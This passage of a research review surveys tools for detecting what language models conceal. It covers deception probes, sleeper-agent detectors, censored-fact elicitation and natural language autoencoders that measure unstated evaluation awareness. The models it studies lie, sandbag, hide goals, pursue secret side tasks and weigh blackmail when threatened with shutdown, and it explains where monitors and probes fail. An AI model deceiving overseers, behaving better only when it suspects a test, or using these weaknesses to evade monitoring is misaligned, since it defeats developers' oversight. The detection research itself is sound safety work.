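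This makes sense because a model that reads about a red car has to represent red whether or not colour affects its decision. Gradients do better because they measure how a fact affects the answer, as an experiment would. An investigator who could choose the situations might learn much the same by changing one fact at a time, but *Pando* provides only ten random situations. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the investigator choose them as a next step.

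*Pando* tests how well tools can recover rules from a small model. It doesn't include reading vectors or probes trained on labelled examples of a concept, so its negative results don't show that those methods would fail. An automated search tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours, but it improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information in the model.

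### Behaviour that researchers did not plant

If planted secrets are unusually easy to find, a fairer test would use something that models already conceal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. For example, Qwen3 models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally correct ones, which shows that they have the information.

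The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3 32B tended to answer falsely, and took the correct facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. Black-box methods recovered many of the facts. One method dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored answer. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the prompt. Training on general examples of honesty also worked well. Over ten answers to each question, it raised the share of facts that a smaller Qwen3 model revealed from 26% to 73%. But having the model write the user's message, which had worked well on the planted secrets, made the results worse.

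False answers could be detected simply by showing the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asking whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini. Probes did about as well as this method on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

That result favours prompting, but any reader who knows the facts can recognise a false claim from the text alone. The labels also don't show what the model represented while writing an answer, only whether the answer is accurate. A refusal to discuss the protests would be a harder test, but the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answer to ones they always refuse.

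In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted and that the models had no evident reason to conceal. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the results of a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

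They collected thousands of such cases and built a test in which a language model reads a transcript and predicts whether a certain change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers find the right answer by making the change and rerunning the model that produced the transcript. They then gave the predictor one of three tools that describe activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. For both models they studied, the predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with other predictors and after an overnight search for better ways to use the tools.

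Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they stand out. If "gold" is active in a model whose prompt never mentions gold, an investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In the programming example, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator needs the connection between the names and the mistake. The tools almost never supplied this connection. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated it for 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

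Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to the prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no more accurately than the other model did when trained on the same data. The training taught facts about a model's behaviour that any model could learn, so there was no sign of privileged access.

The test's designers acknowledge that it includes only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt. White-box tools would be most useful where prompt edits cannot provide an explanation, for instance in deciding whether a model acted as it did because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The designers still regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

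### Comparing the tests

A comparison between tools needs a text-only control, and a direct question is not enough. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models with a secret number in their prompts refused all 160 direct requests for it, but decoders still found information about the number in the models' other output. Comparing a probe with only the direct question would therefore have been subject to the elicitation confounder.

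The tests differ in how well they handle this, and in whether they ask the model at all:

| Test | What is hidden | Source of labels | Prompting baseline | Text-only control | Inability or unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | Word, instruction, gender | Training and prompts | Yes | One prompt and reply | Unwillingness |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours | Training | Yes | Ordinary chat | Unwillingness |
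| Zhong and colleagues | Decision rule | The model's decisions | Yes | Ten decisions | Neither clearly |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Three quirks | Training | No | Ordinary replies | Neither |
| Ashok and colleagues | Knowledge of a topic | Training or instructions | Yes, fixed questions | Text is the only evidence | Unwillingness |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Censored facts | An uncensored model | Yes | Another model reads the answer | Mostly unwillingness |
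| Karvonen and colleagues | Cause of a behaviour | Rerunning edited prompts | Only after training | The transcript | Not separated |

None of these tests isolates a state that a model cannot report. Most of them train a model to withhold something it could otherwise say, so prompting may still get the model to say it. The results may not apply when a model fails to report something without having been trained to withhold it, as when Claude works out a sum one way but says it used the schoolbook method.

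The *Pando* models that learned only to decide come closest to being unable to report a concept. Nobody taught them to hide their rules, and asking for their reasons improved predictions by only 1.4 points. Other copies of the same model learned to explain their rules correctly, so suitable training removes even this inability. Researchers could build a better test by training the decision-only models to explain rules on some scenarios and measuring how accurately they explain rules on others. If a model still couldn't explain a rule that an investigator could recover from its activations, that would be a much stronger case for white-box tools than another test with a secret word.

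## Transfer of detectors from instructed examples to concealed cases

Researchers who need labelled examples of lying usually tell a model to lie. Investigators worry more about models that lie without being told to, whether because of an incentive or something they learned in training. A detector trained only on instructed lies is useful to investigators only if it also catches uninstructed ones.

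Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Enter it as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so that the statement breaks off before it turns out true or false.
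4. Train a linear probe to predict which prompt the model received.
5. Apply the probe to replies that a model wrote without either prompt.

The reply has the same wording after both prompts, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether the reply is true. It has to use some trace that the prompt left in the activations, which might be an intention to deceive or a record of the instruction.

### A worked example

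Suppose instructed lies differ from honest replies by 3 units along a direction for "was told to deceive" and by 1 unit along a perpendicular direction for deception itself. Every direction also has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The best linear probe for these examples points along the difference, (3, 1), which is √10, or about 3.16, units long. In a concealed case, nobody told the model to deceive, so lies differ from honest replies only by (0, 1).

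For a probe along a direction w of length 1, and a difference d between lies and honest replies,

AUROC = Φ(w · d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two replies and both are noisy.

| Probe | Test cases | w · d | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the instructed difference | Instructed | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% |
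| Along the instructed difference | Concealed | 0.32 | 0.59 | 2% |
| Along the concept alone | Concealed | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |

Collecting more instructed lies wouldn't help, because the probe is already the best one for detecting them. Testing on held-out instructed lies would also be misleading, because the probe along the concept alone scores only 0.76 on them. A researcher would therefore reject it in favour of the original probe, which does worse on concealed lies.

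The result also depends on how strongly the model represents the concept. If concealed deception shifted the activations by 10 units instead of 1, the instructed probe would reach 0.99 on concealed cases too. A high score on one set of concealed cases may therefore mean that the probe's direction is right, or that these cases are so distinct that even a poor direction detects them.

### Insider trading and sleeper agents

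In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested the probes on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging in safety evaluations, and that logistic regression did best. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The trading test involves no instruction to lie, so the probes do seem to transfer from instructed examples to concealed deception.

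The probe was less reliable at a fixed threshold than the original results suggested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across many replies, instead of the average score of each reply. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

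False alarms are another weakness. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which probes of this kind often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

A year earlier, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* had reported a better result with a simpler method. Anthropic tested a probe on its sleeper agents, models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, so it knew when they would misbehave. It built the probe from pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Although these pairs contain no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour, the probe achieved AUROCs above 0.99. The same pairs worked across several base models and triggers, and for two kinds of misbehaviour, writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

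The probe probably succeeded more because of how sleeper agents work than because of its own quality. The prominent signal that Anthropic found in their activations corresponds to the 10-unit shift in the worked example. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar probe from the same research, based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It had an AUROC of 0.549 on falsehoods that Llama 3.3 70B wrote while playing a character.

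### Quirky models

Researchers can train a probe on truthful answers and test it where the model's answers are systematically wrong, without telling the model to lie. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 models for such tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

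Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how much of a gap each probe closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts sets the ceiling at 0.87, and a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts sets the floor at 0.53. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

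How well a probe transferred depended heavily on its layer. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed from Alice to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Both kinds can do equally well on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's answer agree. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's data.

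These results are good evidence that a model can keep representing the truth while it outputs something else, but weaker evidence about lies, because the models may not be lying. Several tasks ask what a character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks a certain city is a regional capital. "Yes" is an accurate answer about Bob, even if the city isn't one.

Mallen and colleagues also tested an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flags anything far from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But a text search for "Bob" would have scored 1, so this result doesn't show that the alarm would work when nothing in the prompt marks the change.

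### Searching for truth without labels

A probe that needs no labels would avoid instructed examples altogether. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They enter each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

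loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, the probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so a researcher has to settle that separately.

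Properties other than truth also fit this description. A probe that gives 1 to whichever answer a character called Alice would choose and 0 to the other also has zero loss, even if Alice is wrong about everything. The same is true for any yes-or-no property that reverses between the two versions. Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), arguing that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why the method's own safeguard is not enough. Contrast-consistent search removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is the wording ("Yes" or "No"), but the next most prominent difference may still not be what the model knows.

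In the quirky models, contrast-consistent search trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, compared with 75% for a labelled probe that read the same kind of pairs. When trained on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%. This is a serious problem because the main appeal of a label-free method is that it can train on cases that nobody knows how to label. A likely reason for the drop is that Bob's questions make "what this character would answer" another consistent feature for the search to find.

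The method did transfer more predictably than labelled probes. It rarely switched to following the model's output, and its performance on Alice's questions was a good guide to its performance on Bob's.

### Lies that come from training

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. Some lies come from models prompted to lie, and others from specially trained models. For example, one group of models learned to assume the user's gender and deny doing so, and another learned to do badly on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase. Cooney and colleagues report that the instructed probe was close to chance in many of the settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues' black-box method, which asks unrelated yes-or-no questions, was also close to chance in many of them.

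Explicitly prompted lies were much easier to detect. Natarajan and colleagues' version of the instructed probe scored 0.984 on one Liars' Bench setting with such lies, a game in which the model has to be convincing.

Cooney and colleagues then compared prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered quiz questions under 128 prompts, half of which encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. For the trained lies, they built 13 models that deny a hidden behaviour, some adapted from AuditBench. They also added a new detector, a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?". The table below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies.

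| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All of these detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. They did much worse on trained lies, though the size of the drop depends on the measure. The instructed probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the threshold Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat was wrong for these models. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, but choosing one requires labelled examples of concealed lies.

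To test whether fine-tuning had made the probes less accurate, the researchers put the instructions for one hidden behaviour into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B. The prompt gave the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing it. The instructed probe still did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it has trouble with this type of lie even when the model is instructed to tell it. The probe was trained on statements about the world, whereas this lie is about what the model knows. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned model.

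### Matched controls

If a probe detects the instruction, it should fail to distinguish lies from honest replies when both follow the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the ordinary assistant. They scored each answer after its own prompt, then scored both after the character's prompt.

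A further test separated truth from obedience. The user might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
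| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The usual training method (top row) fell below chance once the prompts matched. Training on replies to the same prompt prevented this, but the resulting probe scored worst on obedience. Matching the prompts removes one shortcut but can leave others. The dishonest replies in this probe's training data contradicted facts in the system prompt, so it may have learned to detect any conflict with the prompt.

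Scores this far below 0.5 also fit the worked example. If a feature that was associated with lying in the training data is associated with honesty in the test data, the difference becomes (−3, 1) and the instructed probe's AUROC is 0.04. The probe still responds to the same feature, so it usually scores honest responses higher than lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed the obedience problem by adding questions with a system prompt that instructs the model to answer incorrectly. They included both the wrong answer, which follows the instruction, and the right answer, which does not, and labelled each as true or false. In the worked example, balancing the data this way would remove the 3-unit difference and leave only the concept.

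Von Klinski and colleagues' probe scored best in every column, but they designed both the probe and the obedience test around the same problem. Its shared-prompt result is therefore more impressive than its 1.000 on the obedience test. Other shortcuts probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when the prompts matched. The labels are also debatable, because a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't clearly lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because it could mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

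It would be natural to read a score near zero as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu shows with a small game that this doesn't follow. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for reporting it correctly to an ally and reversing it for a rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the bit is 1" from "the answer I should give is 1", because the two always agree. With rivals they are always opposite, so

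AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they contained the truth in a form that a linear probe could read.

Testing the probe on additional honest conversations would not have revealed the problem. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

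The remedy in this game depends on labelled lies, which an investigator looking for concealed lies doesn't have. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so the separate labels may not explain all of the improvement. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it, which is much easier than detecting a fact the model had to infer.

### Varied instructions

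A different instruction might produce a better probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and no other choice explained more than 3%. The researchers then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, along with control prompts and other ways to phrase the difference between honesty and dishonesty.

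| Choice of prompt | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The usual one | 0.689 |
| The best single prompt, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best prompt for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The improvement from 0.689 to 0.721 is one that an investigator could obtain in practice. The 0.797 is too optimistic, because the researchers ran every probe on each dataset and reported the winner. Some of the matches make sense, though. For lies under pressure about known facts, a prompt about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Prompts about concealment helped most with sandbagging, where the score rose from 0.518 to 0.657. (On Llama 3.3 70B, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported at least 0.96 for sandbagging, so results for one model and dataset may not apply to another.)

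Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations must therefore contain something that separates the lies from the honest replies in each dataset. It may be deception or some quirk of how the researchers collected that dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build a probe for the type of deception they fear most. This seems sensible for a known threat, but it doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what a model is hiding. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied prompts on their larger set of models and found no overall benefit. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains for some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and losses for others, such as Qwen 3.5 27B.

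### Examples from the model's own behaviour

Researchers usually build these detectors by entering a lie as the model's reply, which the model processes but doesn't write. Lies that a model chooses to tell may produce different activations, and the lies themselves may also differ. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that had only an incentive to lie with agents that were instructed to. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time with only the incentive and 88% of the time with the instructions. The uninstructed lies also used fewer tactics, with less omission and fewer invented policies. But the instructions included worked examples of deception, which may account for some of the difference in tactics.

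Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on both sorts of lie from Llama 3.1 70B. The system prompt always contained a true fact. It then either ordered the model to be honest or deceptive about the fact, or described a situation where deceiving the user would pay. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
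|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Training on spontaneous lies was better overall, since it barely reduced performance on instructed lies. The reading vectors for spontaneous and instructed lies had a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so they share a substantial component but are far from identical. In the worked example, the cosine between the instructed difference and the concept is 0.32.

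A harder task revealed a bigger problem than the seemingly modest drop to 0.918. When Luikham used the probes to sort replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, the one trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though it classified almost all of the honest replies correctly.

This remedy is circular, like other ways to label hidden states. Luikham needed GPT-4.1 mini to decide which spontaneous replies were deceptive, and it could do so because the prompt contained the true fact.

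A probe can work on text from a different model. *AgentDecept* replayed records of Gemini agents' actions through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the smaller model's activations. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation reached an AUROC of 0.943, but caught only 36% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate. GLM has no access to Gemini's internal state, so the detector relies entirely on the text. Monitoring an agent this way takes little compute, but it can't reveal anything the agent left out of its record.

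The subject matter of the examples also affects transfer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to choose which replies to send for an expensive check during training. When the probe was trained on one dataset and applied to replies from another, false alarms could become too frequent to be practical.

### Broad training data and larger models

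The most promising results so far come from combining many sources of examples. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games of deception, orders to lie and false reports about tool use. The text of each transcript alone shows whether the final reply is false, so the researchers did not need to establish a hidden belief.

Most of the examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a scripted answer. The earlier reply and the answer about it can each be true or false, and the examples include all four combinations. Because a model that admits to an earlier lie is now being honest, a probe can't succeed just by detecting that lie.

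The largest models in the study wrote none of these transcripts, so a probe doesn't always need examples from the model it monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on three kinds of concealed lie:

- **Answers that a hint has changed.** A model chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, and then a hint pushed it towards another. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the best probe was close to perfect at telling whether the model's answer matched its earlier choice.
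- **Censored political facts.** For Chinese models' answers to sensitive questions, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.
- **Hidden goals.** For five of eight models that deny a goal, AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997. The two that hide the user's gender scored 0.81 and 0.83, and one that deliberately fails at maths scored 0.63.

The low score for the maths model may not be due to a flaw in the probe. When the conversation already included an example of the model failing on purpose, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial is not a lie.

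Cooney and colleagues had built seven of the eight hidden-goal models, and their instructed probe had done poorly on them. Broader data probably explains part of the improvement, but several other things changed too. The new probes can combine many layers and tokens, and they score the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" answer to a follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which may have left out the most ambiguous cases. The probabilities of the models' own answers did about as well as the probes.

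On 14 scenarios in which an agent secretly pursues a side task, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. Probe performance was still improving when all the training data had been used. Simple linear probes did well on most of the large models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89, while probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

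However, the agents in these scenarios were told to carry out the side task. The text monitors couldn't see those instructions, but the activations may have carried traces of them. Detecting the instruction alone would not have produced a perfect score, because steps before the agent began its side task counted as negatives, but it could still have helped distinguish these agents from the honest ones, which had no such instruction. The tests with hidden goals and censored facts are therefore better evidence about concealed cases, even though their tasks were less realistic.

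None of these models had learned to evade the probes, but other research has found that models can learn through training to hide concepts from activation monitors.

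## Translating activations into sentences

To build a reading vector, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples with and without it. They can't do this if they don't yet know which unreported concept to look for.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. A reading vector for "this user's first language is really Russian" might have explained the Russian replies, but nobody had a reason to build one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers came to suspect that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they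 later found such examples.

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens don't need a chosen concept either, but they return single tokens. Sparse autoencoders are limited to a fixed list of features. A sentence can make a claim about the user that no single token expresses.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study, both with further training. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the error of this round trip:

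loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

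The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They ask Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding text that leads to a better reconstruction and penalizing text that moves too far from the verbalizer's initial style.

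The loss doesn't require the verbalizer's statements to be true either. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "this is a test" whenever the model believed it had a real user, and "this is a real user" whenever it believed it was in a test. A reconstructor that had learned the same swap would recover the activations just as well, but a human reader would be misled every time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any such consistent relabelling leaves the reconstruction score unchanged.

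The initial summaries make such an extreme swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it doesn't rule out a consistent swap of meanings, which a paraphrase would preserve.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names. (Some unsupported claims could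 still be accurate about the model's processing, which this check can't assess.)

The descriptions were still informative. A judge who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

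A likely reason is that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king of that dynasty may produce a closer reconstruction than naming no king. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the reward therefore measures how well a description picks out an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

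The loss can also fail to reward true information. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the squared distance between h and a reconstruction u is 2 − 2h · u. If a description leaves several activations possible and their average is μ, the best reconstruction points along μ, and

lowest average loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing left, right, up and down. With no description, the average is zero and the loss is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right still average to zero, so the loss stays at 2. "Right or up" also rules out two, but it lowers the loss to 0.59.

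Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" now helps. On three models, Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

False details matter most when an investigator has to choose between similar accounts. Denamganaï wrote short, true accounts of conversations and changed one or two facts in each to make false versions. A judge that read NLA descriptions of a Qwen model's activations could usually tell which conversation an account came from (AUROC 0.857), but it could barely distinguish true accounts from altered ones (0.615). It scored 0.563 on that second task when it read the description of an unrelated conversation. A judge with the transcript scored 0.999.

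Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also test some descriptions by editing them, as in an experiment where the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

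This is better evidence than a plausible description, because it shows that the edited content can affect the choice. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a representation of the instructions instead of a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers want to detect this awareness even when the model doesn't mention it.

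In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. An NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description showed evaluation awareness, and one positive was enough to flag the transcript. This grader agreed with hand labels from two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

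Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on real conversations.

The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Although there were only two, they suggest that the measure sometimes responds to evaluation as a topic.

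The blackmail test gave the opposite result, with stated awareness higher than measured awareness. One reason is that the statements take up little of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of tokens can miss them. Sampling doesn't explain the whole gap, because the descriptions of tokens right next to the statements didn't mention a test either.

#### Checking the measure

Nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers therefore made three changes that should affect the belief and checked whether measured awareness moved as expected:

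- **Evaluation or real use.** Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluation transcripts than on transcripts of real use.
- **Steering.** The researchers made a steering vector by comparing activations on a prompt that says the model is being tested with those on a matched control. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

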